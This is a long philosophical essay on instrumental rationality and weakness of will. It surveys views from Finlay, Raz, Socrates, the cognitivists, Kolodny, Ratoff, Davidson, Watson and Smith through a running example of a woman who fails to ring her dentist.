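Finlay draws a more radical conclusion from the condition, that there is no instrumental norm at all. He thinks a command of reason would have to be at least logically possible to violate, and so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. He argues that no version of the instrumental norm meets both requirements. Lavin's perfectly rational agent doesn't undermine this argument, because Finlay requires only that failure be logically possible, not that any actual person be likely to fail.

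Finlay begins with a simple version of the norm and revises it until it is reasonable:

1. *If you desire an end and an action is a means to it, you ought to take the action.* This could require superhuman feats, or means you have never heard of. If there are several alternative means, it requires all of them.
2. *If you desire an end and believe that an action you can perform is necessary for it, you ought to perform the action.* Where three routes would do, the necessary action is to take one of the three. But someone who tries and falls over because his shoelaces are tied together is clumsy, not irrational. And a husband who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring, and can get one only by stealing it, should drop the plan.
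3. *In that case, you ought to try to perform the action or stop desiring the end.* Suppose a man values world peace but believes that the only means to it is to slaughter half the world's population. He can reasonably go on valuing peace and do nothing about it.
4. *If you intend an end and believe that an action is necessary for it, you ought to intend the action or stop intending the end.*

The last version is close to the wide-scope norm, and Finlay agrees that it is reasonable. He takes "willing an end" to mean intending it, because an intention lasts from the decision to the action. He rules out deciding because a decision is over in a moment and the norm is supposed to apply afterwards. He also rules out actively exerting oneself, since someone who decides tonight to drive to work tomorrow isn't exerting herself tonight. Once the time for action comes, he thinks, intending to do something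 is the same as trying to do it.

But Finlay also thinks that nobody could violate this version. Someone who intends to save a tooth intends to act so as to save it, and so intends the necessary means, whatever it is. It doesn't immediately follow that the woman intends to ring. Finlay gives the example of someone who turns on a light to avoid stepping on a kitten, knowing that this will also startle the fish. Turning on the light and startling the fish are the same action, but the person intends only to turn on the light.

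Finlay's explanation is that to intend something is to be disposed to keep track of it in one's deliberations. If the bulb blew, this man would look for a torch, not for another way to startle the fish. Because he believes he needs light to see the kitten, he is bound to keep track of the light in trying to do so. Finlay concludes that anyone who intends an end and believes that a certain action is necessary for it also intends the action.

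The argument is weakest in claiming that these efforts are *bound* to keep track of the means. A disposition can be present without showing itself. A glass in a padded box is still fragile, though it doesn't break when someone drops the box. Likewise, the woman may be disposed to pursue whatever she thinks will save her tooth, even while fear stops her from acting on that disposition for a few minutes. Finlay could insist that she intends the end only while she is actually keeping track of the means, but then people would seem to lose most of their intentions whenever they fell asleep. He does suggest that we may only be using a convenient simplification when we credit people with intentions they have overlooked, but that is a lot to accept for the sake of the argument.

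Intending to act now amounts to trying, but this doesn't help Finlay, because it shows only that the woman doesn't intend to ring, which everyone accepts. Her end is to save the tooth, which the treatment will do later, and Finlay himself allows that intending need not amount to trying when the thing intended lies in the future.

Finlay also tries to explain away philosophers' usual examples. In one of Korsgaard's, a woman is determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror at the last moment. Finlay says she no longer seems at all resolved to ride as she walks away. A smoker who means to quit can have one more cigarette and still quit tomorrow. If he has resolved never to smoke again after a certain time, Finlay says he can't imagine the smoker lighting up with that intention intact. The smoker may have given up on quitting, decided that this cigarette will be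 the last, or told himself that the deadline hasn't passed yet in the Pacific time zone.

Finlay is persuasive about the smoker, but the smoker is a poor test. He knows that lighting up makes his end impossible to achieve, so it is natural to think that he has given it up. A minute before six, the woman with the tooth can still save it just by ringing, so it is easier to believe that she still has her end than to believe the same of the smoker.

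Finlay denies that there is an instrumental norm, but he still uses the word "ought". On his view, we always judge what someone ought to do relative to some end. A person watching a crime documentary can say that the murderer should have used a gun, without thinking that reason commanded it. The woman ought to ring relative to the end of saving the tooth, but ought not to relative to the end of avoiding the drill. Finlay also doesn't deny that people are irrational in the everyday sense, which he thinks may just mean that they act on a passing desire against their stable ones. A footballer who commits a foul in a rage and costs his team the match is irrational in this way. This account of irrationality is close to Sinhababu's, except that Finlay doesn't think it gives us a norm connecting ends with means.

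He admits that his argument covers only necessary means. People may also be irrational when they choose a worse means over a better one for no good reason, and he sees that his opponents might escape through this gap. He thinks he could extend the argument to close it, but he doesn't do so in *Against All Reason?*

### Raz: failure without a separate norm

Raz also denies that there is a distinct instrumental norm, but unlike Finlay he thinks that people irrationally fail to take the means to their ends, and so violate the general standards of rationality. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), he argues that if the woman has a good enough reason to save her tooth, she has a reason to follow any one of the plans that would save it, and that her decision to save it adds no further reason.

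Part of Raz's case is that people can rationally have ends without yet intending any means. Someone may intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years, do nothing about it for ten, and then drop the idea. A harder example is a smoker who has tried and failed to quit by cutting down gradually. He now believes that the only plan that will work is one that requires him to stop completely as soon as he adopts it, but he is still working up the nerve to adopt it. Raz thinks the smoker isn't irrational yet.

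These examples count against Broome's claim that rationality requires us to intend whatever we believe is necessary for an end we intend. But they don't count against the more careful definition, which applies only when the agent believes she has to form the intention *now*. The smoker thinks he must adopt the plan at some point, but not necessarily this evening. If he believed tonight was his last chance, it would be much harder to excuse him if he still hadn't adopted it by midnight. Raz's examples narrow the instrumental norm but don't show that we can do without it.

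Raz can still explain why the smoker would be irrational at midnight. He says people usually think their goals are worth pursuing, so they think they have reasons to take the means. Someone who doesn't take them is failing to respond to the reasons she thinks she has, and we don't need a separate instrumental norm to criticise that. This explanation works well for the woman with the tooth, but less well for Wallace's book-burner, who may see nothing good in his end. If he is incoherent, it isn't because he is ignoring a reason he thinks he has. Raz could deny that anyone can have an end he sees nothing good in, but people do seem to act this way out of spite.

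### What survives without the condition

The condition that a norm must be possible to break is more plausible for advice than for assessment. There would be no point in telling the trained woman to do something she couldn't fail to do. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what someone has reason to do, which is what she wants to know when she deliberates or asks for advice, from what it would be coherent for her to do. We can judge that the trained woman's attitudes fit together even if they could never have failed to. If the instrumental norm is a standard for such judgements, it may not need to be possible to break.

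Rejecting the condition that a norm must be possible to break doesn't affect the view that people can knowingly fail their instrumental norms, because Korsgaard, Sinhababu and Smith each give an account of how this happens that doesn't rely on the condition. Raz's view that people fail but violate only general principles of rationality is also unaffected.

Humeans who think the will is the strongest desire gain the most, because they can say that there is an instrumental norm and that nobody knowingly violates it. They would still have to explain why it is a norm and not just a regularity. Finlay loses his main argument against the norm, though he can still say that nobody intends an end without intending the means she believes necessary. To deny that there is a norm, he would have to rely on his claim that we can explain everything people say about means and ends without one.

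If we reject only the weak and strong readings and keep the logical one, the Humean position is less secure. It survives if people always follow their strongest desire because of how human psychology happens to work. But if they do so because of what "willing" means, no possible agent could break the norm, and Finlay would be right that there is no norm.

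## Whether the failure is a failure of belief

Suppose that the woman with the infected tooth really can intend to save it, believe that she must now decide to ring, and not decide to. Something has then gone wrong in her, and the fault might lie in her beliefs. Socrates gives an early argument that the fault lies in belief in Plato's *Protagoras*. He thinks that people who do the worse of two things have misjudged how good or bad those things are. Modern cognitivists about instrumental reason think instead that the woman's beliefs don't fit together, even if she has judged the tooth and the drill correctly.

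### Socrates on near and distant goods

Socrates starts from the popular view that someone can know what is best and do something else because pleasure, pain or fear overcomes him. People who say this, he complains, treat knowledge like a slave that the passions drag about. He gets his imagined opponents to agree that they call things good or bad only for the pleasure or pain that comes of them, sooner or later. He then argues roughly as follows:

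1. A man supposedly does what he knows to be bad because pleasure overcomes him.
2. Pleasure is the good, so he does what he knows to be bad because good overcomes him.
3. The good he gets must be smaller than the bad that comes with it, since otherwise he would not have gone wrong.
4. So he chooses a smaller good at the price of a greater bad.
5. Nobody who saw the sizes correctly would do that, so he has got them wrong.

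Socrates also explains the error. He thinks pleasures and pains, like physical objects, look larger from close up than from a distance. People therefore need an art of measurement, which would show them the true sizes and stop appearances from misleading them. At five to six the drill is near and the years of chewing are far off, so on this account the woman overestimates how bad the drill is compared with losing the tooth, which is a mistake like taking vinegar for vodka.

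The fifth step relies on the premise that people always do what they think best, which people who hold the popular view deny. Nearness also need not distort judgement. A thumb at arm's length covers the moon, but nobody concludes that the thumb is bigger. Hume and Sinhababu think that a pain's nearness can affect what a person wants even while she judges the pain's size correctly. Socrates simply trusts that correct measurement would cancel this effect.

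His argument is also about akrasia, not the instrumental norm. If the woman overestimates how bad the drill will be and decides to leave the tooth untreated, she is coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case, taken from John Broome, of incoherence without any false belief. A man's hotel is on fire, he intends to live, and he knows that he will escape only if he intends to go through the open window. He sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the fire kills him. As with Raz's cheerful car buyer, the singing makes it harder to believe that he intends to live. But Korsgaard lists grief and depression among the causes of such failures, and a man numb with grief might intend to live and still sit there.

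### Three derivations

Cognitivists can accept that the man on the windowsill is right about the fire. They start from the idea that intending something partly consists in having, or lacking, certain beliefs about it, and they try to explain norms on intentions by norms on beliefs. Their main norm of belief is closure, the rational requirement that if you believe P, and believe that if P then Q, you believe Q. They disagree about how much belief an intention involves.

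Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya hold that someone who intends to do a thing believes that she will do it. Applied to the woman just before six, their view gives:

1. I will save my tooth. (Her intention involves this belief.)
2. I will save my tooth only if I now intend to ring. (This is her belief about the means.)
3. I now intend to ring. (Closure requires her to believe this, given 1 and 2.)

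She can comply with closure by dropping the first belief, and with it her intention to save the tooth, or by dropping the second. Either also satisfies the instrumental norm. But she can also comply with closure by coming to believe the third line, that she intends to ring, whereas the instrumental norm requires the intention itself. To close this gap, a cognitivist has to assume either that nobody can be mistaken in believing that she intends something, or that such a mistake is irrational. Setiya makes the second assumption.

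Wallace thinks it enough that she believes success possible. A person may want global warming to stop at once while knowing that it can't, but she can't intend that. The derivation then runs:

1. It is possible for me to save my tooth. (Her intention involves this belief.)
2. It is possible for me to save my tooth only if I now intend to ring. (This is her belief about the means.)
3. I do not intend to ring. (She is aware of this.)
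4. It is not possible for me to save my tooth. (This follows from 2 and 3.)

The fourth line contradicts the first. The third line contains the extra assumption, which Wallace calls minimal self-awareness: if she doesn't intend to ring, she believes that she doesn't.

Robert Binkley holds the still weaker view that someone who intends an end does not believe she will fail to achieve it.

1. I do not intend to ring. (She is aware of this.)
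2. If I do not intend to ring, I will not save my tooth. (This is her belief about the means.)
3. I will not save my tooth. (Closure requires her to believe this, given 1 and 2.)

As long as she intends to save the tooth, she doesn't believe the third line, so she accepts two premises without drawing their conclusion. If she drew it, she would lose the intention. Binkley's derivation, like Wallace's, works only if she knows what she does not intend.

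### Intending without expecting to succeed

The claim that intending involves believing one will succeed is the easiest to doubt. Bratman describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he tends to go on autopilot once he is on his bicycle. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't. Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, adds a man who intends to lift a heavy log off his porch but has no opinion about whether he will manage it. The woman gave the treatment only a nine-in-ten chance of working, so she may not believe outright that she will save her tooth.

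Harman replies that such people intend only to try. Brunero points out that this protects the claim about belief but ruins the explanation. The cyclist believes that he will get to the bookshop only if, at the right moment, he intends to turn left into Bookstore Lane. If he doesn't form that intention then, he seems incoherent. But he doesn't need it to *try* to get there, since last time he tried and rode straight past. So if he intends only to try, he already has every intention he thinks he needs, and the cognitivist has to say that nothing is wrong with him.

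Velleman replies that "intend" can mean either having a plan whose outcome one regards as settled or having a goal one may not reach. Only plans involve believing that one will succeed. But the instrumental norm seems to apply to goals as well. The man with the log would be incoherent if he had the goal of lifting it, believed he would succeed only if he intended to bend his knees, and did not intend to bend them.

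Velleman also argues that without a belief in success we couldn't explain the norm at all. Suppose he intends to fly to Chicago but often forgets his trips, so he has no view about whether he will go. It is then unclear why he should have to buy a ticket that may go to waste. Brunero answers that Velleman doesn't have to buy it, because the wide-scope norm also lets him give up the trip.

Intentions can also clash without a belief that they will succeed. In another of Brunero's examples, a farmer grows five kinds of fruit and brings four of them to market each day, chosen at random. A shopper who knows this can think, of any one kind, that she will probably get some. She would still be irrational if she intended to buy all five kinds. *Why Cognitivism?* reviews the standard arguments that intending entails believing one will succeed, and finds none of them compelling.

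The cyclist is not a counterexample to Wallace's weaker claim, since he surely thinks that he can stop at the bookshop. But it seems that one can intend to go shopping this evening without any view on whether the town's only mall is open. Brunero also doubts that the woman's beliefs, as Wallace lists them, contradict each other. It is consistent to think that Hank can go to Nashville, that he isn't going to Tennessee, and that he can't go to Nashville without going to Tennessee. Likewise, the woman can consistently think that she can save her tooth, that she doesn't intend to ring, and that she can't save the tooth without intending to ring. Although she can't save it without deciding to ring, she could still decide to.

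Wallace, however, uses a looser notion of possibility, on which "possible" means possible given what the person takes for granted. He says that someone may believe he can get to campus by eleven only if he sets out in his car by half past ten, while granting that a helicopter might come and fetch him. If the woman takes it for granted that she isn't going to decide, then she can't save the tooth in this sense, and the contradiction returns.

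Even Binkley's claim has opponents. Elizabeth Anscombe describes a prisoner who intends not to break down under torture but is as certain as he can be that he will. Richard Holton accepts the example. Brunero replies that the prisoner may intend only to hold out for as long as he can, and he isn't certain he will fail at that. Brunero also weakens the claim further, so that intending an end requires only not believing that one will *certainly* fail. This is plausible because intentions guide further planning, and it is hard to see what plans anyone would make for an end she was certain she would miss.

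A more serious difficulty arises if the woman puts her beliefs together. On Binkley's view, she stops intending to save the tooth as soon as she concludes that she won't, so she is no longer incoherent. On Harman's view, she would have to plainly believe both that she will save it and that she won't. Brunero makes the same point about Wallace's view, if that view is read in terms of what a person's beliefs rule out. If a person who notices her own irrationality no longer thinks success possible, she doesn't intend the end and so has no irrationality to notice, which Brunero finds implausible.

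So a cognitivist can allow that the woman knows every relevant fact, but has trouble allowing that she puts those facts together while she still has the intention. People do go for minutes without putting together what they know, but the woman is looking at the phone, disgusted with herself, and seems to have put it together already.

### Mistakes about one's own intentions

The derivations fail if the woman wrongly thinks that she intends to ring. Her beliefs are then coherent, since she thinks that the tooth depends on her intending to ring and that she does intend to. Yet she violates the instrumental norm.

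Wallace replies that we can normally be aware of our intentions easily, so it is irrational to be wrong about them. He adds that if someone goes on sincerely believing that she intends to ring, the belief will start to shape her deliberations much as an intention would. He also doubts that the norm applies to deeply buried intentions, such as one to avenge an imagined slight from childhood. He may be right about those, but ordinary forgetting is harder to dismiss. In one of Bratman's examples, someone has moved a shopping trip from Friday to Thursday and momentarily forgotten the change. She is wrong about what she intends, but that need not make her incoherent.

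Brunero therefore suggests that the cognitivist concede that a person who is wrong about her own intentions isn't instrumentally irrational. Someone who doesn't know the means to her end isn't irrational for not taking them, and neither is someone who trusts, perhaps wrongly, that she will form the intention later. The concession makes little difference here, because the woman knows at five to six that she has not decided.

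### What the evidence supports

Brunero's strongest objection applies to people who do know their own minds. When someone accepts two premises but not their conclusion, norms of belief determine how she should resolve the conflict. If the evidence for the premises is good, she should accept the conclusion. On Binkley's account, one of the woman's premises is that she doesn't intend to ring. She has excellent evidence for this from introspection, and none against it. If she also keeps her belief about the means, she should conclude that she won't save the tooth, and so give up the end. It would be irrational to drop the belief that she doesn't intend to ring instead. But the instrumental norm permits her to ring, and most people would think that the better response.

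A cognitivist could reply that deciding to ring would change her evidence and give her every reason to stop believing that she doesn't intend to. This is true, but no norm of belief recommends changing the evidence. Suppose a man sees that his soup will boil over unless he turns down the heat, and that he hasn't turned it down. He can make his prediction false by turning the knob, but norms of belief equally permit him to watch the soup boil over, provided he expects it to.

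Cognitivism also explains few kinds of practical irrationality. Wallace's version doesn't explain why it is irrational to intend to go to tonight's game while also intending not to go, since one can consistently believe that each is possible. Brunero says that nobody has given a cognitivist explanation of what is wrong with akrasia either. He accepts that instrumental incoherence may always come with incoherent beliefs, but denies that those beliefs explain what is wrong with it. The objection about evidence is a good reason to agree with him.

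### Kolodny: not following one's own judgement

Niko Kolodny's account also gives the agent's beliefs a central part, but they are beliefs about her reasons, and her fault is that she doesn't follow them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the account has two stages. The first tries to show that an incoherent agent always has something to put right:

1. While the woman doesn't intend to ring, and ought to know it, her evidence is that she won't save the tooth.
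2. So she has no reason to go on intending to save it, and some reason not to, assuming that there is always some reason against holding an intention.
3. So it would be better to have neither intention than to intend the end without the means.

This doesn't imply that she should give up her intention about the tooth, because having both intentions may be better still. But she can know that some specific change is needed, and in the second stage Kolodny says that she should therefore form a view about which one. If she concludes that she ought to ring, rationality requires her to follow that conclusion.

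This view doesn't need to posit a separate requirement of instrumental coherence. When a friend tells the woman that she is being irrational, the friend is only pointing out what the woman already thinks she has reason to do. Kolodny concludes that the norm's authority is merely apparent, since the woman may be wrong about her reasons.

The account fits her well, because she thinks she ought to ring. It also allows for knowing failure more easily than cognitivism does. If akrasia is possible, she can draw all the conclusions there are to draw and still not act on them.

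Agents who become coherent by defying their own judgement pose a problem for Kolodny. Suppose someone intends to kill her boss, believes that she will succeed only if she intends to poison the office coffee, and hasn't formed that intention. She knows that she ought to give up the killing, but she resolves to poison the coffee instead. She now seems to satisfy some requirement that she violated before. Kolodny can't say what it is, because she had already formed a view about what she ought to do and has just gone against it.

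Kolodny could deny that the poisoner satisfies any norm, and we may be reluctant to give a poisoner credit. But the same question arises for the woman who thinks she would be better off without her tooth and intends to keep it out of vanity. If she rings the dentist to save it, she too acts against her judgement, yet her intentions now fit together, as they didn't a minute earlier. It is hard to see why this would be an illusion. Kolodny may have explained what is usually wrong with people who don't take the means to their ends, but apparently not what is wrong in every case.

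### Why another belief would not help

Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, who accepts an argument's premises but won't draw its conclusion, is also relevant to whether the failure could be one of belief. Korsgaard used him against people who think that knowing a norm is enough to make someone follow it. Peter Railton and James Dreier draw other lessons from him.

Railton imagines a sceptic who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality. By asking, she shows that she already cares whether complying would advance her ends. This commitment cannot be just one more end that she might drop, since adding ends leads to the same regress as adding premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies, following Ralph Wedgwood, that the sceptic may think of instrumental rationality as a capacity she exercises and still ask why she should.

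Dreier compares giving reasons for belief with giving reasons for action. Normally I can give you a reason to believe something by getting you to accept premises that imply it. This doesn't work with the Tortoise, who accepts the premises but refuses to draw the conclusion. Similarly, nobody can give reasons for action to a person who never moves from ends to means. Dreier infers that a person must accept instrumental rationality to be open to reasons at all, and that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental. The second inference seems too quick, because what a person must be able to do to respond to reasons doesn't settle what reasons there are. The evidence may give even the Tortoise a reason to believe the conclusion.

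The regress refutes the idea that the woman merely lacks a belief, but it raises a problem for Socrates too. Even after she has measured the drill and the tooth correctly, she must still act on the result, and no further measurement will make her do so. Socrates therefore has to assume that people are built to act on such results.

But on Binkley's version of cognitivism, the woman accepts two premises and hasn't drawn the conclusion, which is much the Tortoise's position. Cognitivists can welcome the comparison, because it shows that people can fail to apply what they accept when working out what is true as well as when deciding what to do. Since cognitivists don't say that the woman lacks a premise, the regress doesn't refute them. It does show that they can't make the failure less puzzling by treating it as a failure of belief, because they still have to explain how someone can hold the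 premises clearly in mind and not draw the conclusion.

### Ratoff: deciding as predicting

Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, goes much further than other cognitivists, who leave at least some of practical reason unchanged. He proposes that desires and intentions are beliefs, that deciding what to do is predicting what one will do, and that reasons for action are a kind of evidence about one's future actions. The view's main attraction is simplicity, since a theory of the mind would then need only one kind of state and one kind of norm.

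On this view, means-end reasoning is a search for causes. Suppose a man predicts that he will eat a burrito for lunch. The most likely cause would be that he walks to the food truck and buys one, so he infers that he will. The most likely cause of those actions would be his muscles contracting in a certain order, so he unconsciously predicts that they are about to contract that way. This prediction makes them contract.

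Not every prediction about oneself is an intention. A party guest may decide to tell a risqué joke and foresee that it will offend his host, without intending the offence. Bratman's pessimistic actor believes that he will stumble over his lines, and that this very belief will make him stumble, but he doesn't intend to. Ratoff therefore defines an intention to do something as the belief that one will do it intentionally because this very belief exerts rational pressure on one to do it. The actor doesn't have to plan his stumbling, but if the woman predicts that she will save her tooth, and believes that she will do so only if she starts planning now, she must start planning or give up one of those beliefs. Otherwise, she is reasoning badly about what will happen.

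The theory has some strange results. Suppose the surgery has two phone lines and she is equally likely to use either. Norms of belief seem to require her to suspend judgement about which number she will dial, and then she would dial neither. Ratoff suggests there may always be some difference that makes one option more likely. He also assumes, without defending it, that intending to do something entails believing one will do it, so Bratman's cyclist remains a problem for him.

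The objection about evidence is even stronger here. On Ratoff's view, a person's reasons for pursuing an end come from a history of people, including herself, acting to bring such things about. Suppose the woman has intended ten times to see a dentist and has put it off every time. That record is evidence that she will put it off again. Ratoff can say that believing she will go would help make it true, but her record is also evidence about whether it would. So on this view, people with the worst records would have the least reason to decide to do better.

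Ratoff leaves akrasia to a separate paper, and has since defended the same reduction again (Ratoff 2024). Akrasia looks like a hard case for him. If reasons for action are evidence about what one will do, then judging that one has most reason to ring seems to be judging that, on the evidence, one will ring. A woman who judged this and still didn't intend to ring would be refusing to believe what she took her own evidence to show, which is much odder than being afraid of the dentist.

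## Whether motivation can depart from judgement

Suppose the woman with the infected tooth has judged the tooth and the drill correctly and can see everything that follows from her beliefs. If something still goes wrong at five to six, it must be that her motivation doesn't follow her judgement. Many people would say this happens to them every week, but philosophers have struggled to explain how it could.

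Akrasia and instrumental incoherence are different failures. But if someone can judge that ringing is best and not be moved to ring, she can presumably also fail to be moved when she sees that her end requires ringing. So philosophical work on akrasia is relevant here too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) points out that nobody is puzzled when a person books a week in Paris although she knows that a week in Peoria would be cheaper, because cost is only one consideration. Her choice is much odder if she is convinced that Peoria is better all things considered and still freely books Paris. We then start to suspect that she really thought Paris was better.

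R. M. Hare held that someone who doesn't do what she says she ought to do either can't do it or doesn't really think she ought to. On his view, "I ought to ring" guides conduct because it implies a command to oneself, "Let me ring", which answers the question "What shall I do?" Nobody sincerely accepts a command to herself if she could carry it out now and doesn't. So a woman who says she ought to ring, and could, but just sits by the phone may mean only that most people would say she ought to.

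Both of these happen, but they don't seem to cover every case. J. L. Austin imagines helping himself to two portions of an ice cream divided into one portion for each person at the table. He doesn't lose control of himself or wolf it down. He says we often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

The other extreme, that judging an act best has no special connection with doing it, can't be right either, since people usually work out what is best in order to settle what to do. Hare replies that, without such a connection, not doing what you think best would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest in the vicinity and picking up a different one.

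### Davidson's three claims

Donald Davidson looked for a position between these extremes in his 1970 paper *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* He thought three claims were true:

1. If a person wants to do one thing more than another, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do the first intentionally if she does either intentionally.
2. If she judges that it would be better to do one thing than another, she wants to do it more.
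3. People sometimes intentionally do one thing although they believe they could do another and judge that, all things considered, the other would be better.

These claims look inconsistent. If the woman judges that ringing is better than sitting still, she wants to ring more than she wants to sit still. She believes she could do either, so if she intentionally does one of them, she rings. Yet the third claim seems to allow that she may judge ringing better and intentionally sit still.

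Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered", which appear only in the third claim. He thinks that we begin deliberating with judgements about particular considerations. For example, ringing is better in light of the infection, and sitting still is better in light of the drill. These judgements don't contradict each other, and neither entitles the woman to conclude that ringing is simply better or simply worse. She can then weigh several considerations together, and finally all of them. But the judgement "in light of everything I can think of, ringing is better" has the same form. In making it, she relates ringing to a body of reasons but doesn't yet conclude that ringing is simply better.

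Davidson's weak-willed agent has judged that her reasons as a whole favour ringing, but she has not reached the unconditional judgement that ringing is better. Only an unconditional judgement guarantees that her desire to ring is the stronger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to a detective who notes that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that he did it.

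She makes no logical mistake, since the unconditional judgement doesn't follow from the conditional one. Davidson thinks she is irrational because she violates the principle of continence, which requires her to do what she judges best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare compare this to the rule in inductive reasoning that one should believe the hypothesis that all the evidence supports. The woman has a reason for sitting still, which is to escape the drill. But if asked why she is sitting still when she thinks her reasons favour ringing, she has no answer, so her own behaviour makes no sense to her.

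Davidson therefore accepts one kind of akrasia but rules out another. On his view, nobody can freely and intentionally act against an unconditional judgement about what is better. According to Tenenbaum, he even thinks that the weak-willed agent reaches an unconditional judgement in favour of what she does. The woman would then think both that her reasons as a whole favour ringing and that sitting still is better, which brings Davidson closer to Socrates than he first appears.

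Michael Bratman gives a case that seems to go further than Davidson allows. Sam is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, though he needs to get up early with a clear head. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink when his reasons for abstaining are so much stronger. Sam answers that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam has summed up his reasons without drawing the conclusion. But Sam seems to have drawn it, and the woman by the phone could give her friend much the same answer.

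It seems better to keep the second claim as a norm and reject it as a law. A person who judges that ringing is better ought to want to ring more, and normally she will, but how strongly she desires something can differ from how much she values it. Alfred Mele defends a similar view and, like Sinhababu, attributes some of the difference to how near a reward is. On this view, Sam's case is possible, and a judgement about what is best still differs from one about which stone is roundest.

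Davidson's later work may leave more room for instrumental incoherence than for cases like Sam's. In *Intending* (1978), he identified an intention with an unconditional judgement in favour of an action. On this view, if the woman intends to save her tooth, she has judged unconditionally in favour of saving it. But she may not yet have made such a judgement in favour of ringing, even though she believes the tooth depends on it. Davidson's first two claims don't guarantee that one judgement will lead to the other.

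Some philosophers doubt that acting against one's better judgement is always a failure. Nomy Arpaly imagines Emily, who thinks she ought to finish her doctorate in chemistry. Whenever she reviews the decision, she discounts how restless and sad the work makes her. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgement, but she may be doing what she has most reason to do and what fits most of her other beliefs and desires. Defenders of the traditional view reply that she still reasoned badly, because she ignored her own conclusion. Both sides can be right, since Arpaly assesses what Emily does and the defenders assess how she came to do it.

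### Watson's three drinkers

If a desire can move someone against her judgement, it is tempting to say that it forces her. Gary Watson made this worry precise with an example that Hieronymi (2007), in *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame*, quotes at length. A woman takes a drink that she ought not to take, because it will leave her unfit to meet some of her obligations. There seem to be three ways this could happen:

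- She is reckless. She knows the risk and accepts it, so she acts in accordance with her judgement.
- She is weak. She judges that she should not drink, and she drinks because she lacks self-control.
- She is compelled. She judges that she should not drink, but her desire is irresistible.

Watson challenges the obvious way to separate the weak drinker from the compelled one, which is to say that the weak one could have resisted. He asks why, in that case, she didn't. If she decided that resisting wasn't worth the effort, she changed her mind about what was best, and is closer to the reckless drinker. If she tried but misjudged the effort needed, she made a mistake about herself. If she did neither, it is hard to explain why she didn't resist except by saying that she couldn't.

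Watson concludes that the weak drinker may have been no more able to resist at that moment than the compelled one. He distinguishes them by what we may expect of people. Someone is weak if a person with normal self-control would have resisted a desire of that strength, and compelled if even such a person would have given in. We can still blame the weak drinker, because she could and should have acquired the skills that most people learn growing up.

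This may be a sensible way to decide whom to blame, but it threatens the idea that a rational agent can knowingly fail. If the woman with the tooth couldn't have decided to ring, then she is rather like someone whose phone line is dead, except that the obstacle is her own fear. Her three attitudes would still be instrumentally incoherent. But the incoherence would show only that fear had disabled her will, which is compatible with the view that an agent never knowingly fails while her will is working. Watson's standard also depends on other people. If everyone else became braver about dentists overnight, a woman who had been compelled on Wednesday would be merely weak on Thursday, though she hadn't changed.

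*Weakness and compulsion* offers a different distinction. It treats compulsion as a defect of thought rather than motivation, because the compelled person doesn't desire to do what she does. This fits someone who washes her hands for the fortieth time and takes no satisfaction in it. It would also mean that the woman by the phone isn't compelled, since she does want to avoid the drill. But wanting to avoid it doesn't show that she could have done anything else.

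### Capacities that people have and do not use

Michael Smith thinks the two drinkers really do differ in what they could have done. He already relies on a capacity to combine desires with beliefs about means, which someone may have and fail to exercise. But Watson argues that nobody has explained what an unexercised capacity is. In *Rational Capacities*, Smith tries to explain it by starting from a failure of thought.

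Smith imagines John failing to answer a question in the middle of a complicated philosophical argument. In one version, Ignorant John goes home, reads some papers, and learns the answer from them. In the other, the answer comes to Blanking John as he drives home, and he thinks "Oh dear! Of course!" Smith wants to say that only Blanking John could have answered at the time.

Coming closer to answering doesn't explain why Blanking John had the capacity to answer and Ignorant John didn't. If a scientist had tampered with Blanking John's brain to make him blank, a great deal would have to change before he gave the answer, but he would still have the capacity to give it. Ignorant John lacks that capacity even though the answer could easily have popped into his head for no reason.

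Smith concludes that no single possibility can show whether someone has a capacity, so we have to look at what the person would do across many slightly different situations. If Blanking John would have answered if the question had come a minute later, or had slightly different content, then he could have answered the question he was actually asked. Smith adds that some common structure in him has to explain these successes, so a man with a separate mechanism for each wording of the question wouldn't have the capacity.

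We can test the woman in the same way, by imagining twenty afternoons that differ slightly from this one. On one it is raining, on another a friend has just rung, and on another the surgery has a kinder receptionist. If she decides to ring on eighteen of them, and the same ability to act on what she sees explains all eighteen, then she could have decided to ring today. If she rings on none, she probably couldn't have. If she rings on one, but only because a bee startles her into pressing the button, we learn nothing about her capacity.

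It matters whether her fear is the same on all these afternoons. Smith says we should first ignore a person's emotions to see whether she has the capacity, and then consider them to see whether they undermine it. If the woman rings on most of the afternoons when she isn't afraid and on none when she is, then fear explains her silence and Smith would excuse her. If she rings on most of them even when she is afraid, then today she failed to use a capacity she had.

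On Smith's account, a rational agent can therefore fail knowingly, because the capacity she doesn't use is the one that makes her rational. The account also allows for borderline cases, since there may be no fact about whether someone who would ring on ten afternoons out of twenty has a weak capacity or almost none. But the woman isn't compelled merely because she didn't ring given exactly how she was at five to six, since by that standard nobody could ever have done anything except what they did.

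Hieronymi objects that Smith has shown only that the person might have done better, not that doing better was up to her. A person might have a heart attack even though her heart is sound enough that in most similar situations she would not. In Smith's sense she had the capacity not to have one, but this doesn't show that she controlled whether she had it. Smith admits that we may eventually have to say that a person just blanked, and leave any further explanation to brain science. Hieronymi thinks that a failure like this is, if anything, easier to forgive, because it is such weak evidence of what the person is normally like.

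She is right that this is an odd foundation for blame. We don't usually blame Blanking John. But the woman can fail by her own standard without deserving blame. When the answer comes to him in the car, Blanking John recognises that he had what he needed and didn't use it, whereas Ignorant John has no such failure to recognise. At ten past six the woman may have a similar experience. Smith's account explains why she would be right to think she had fallen short of her own standard, whether or not anyone else should blame her.

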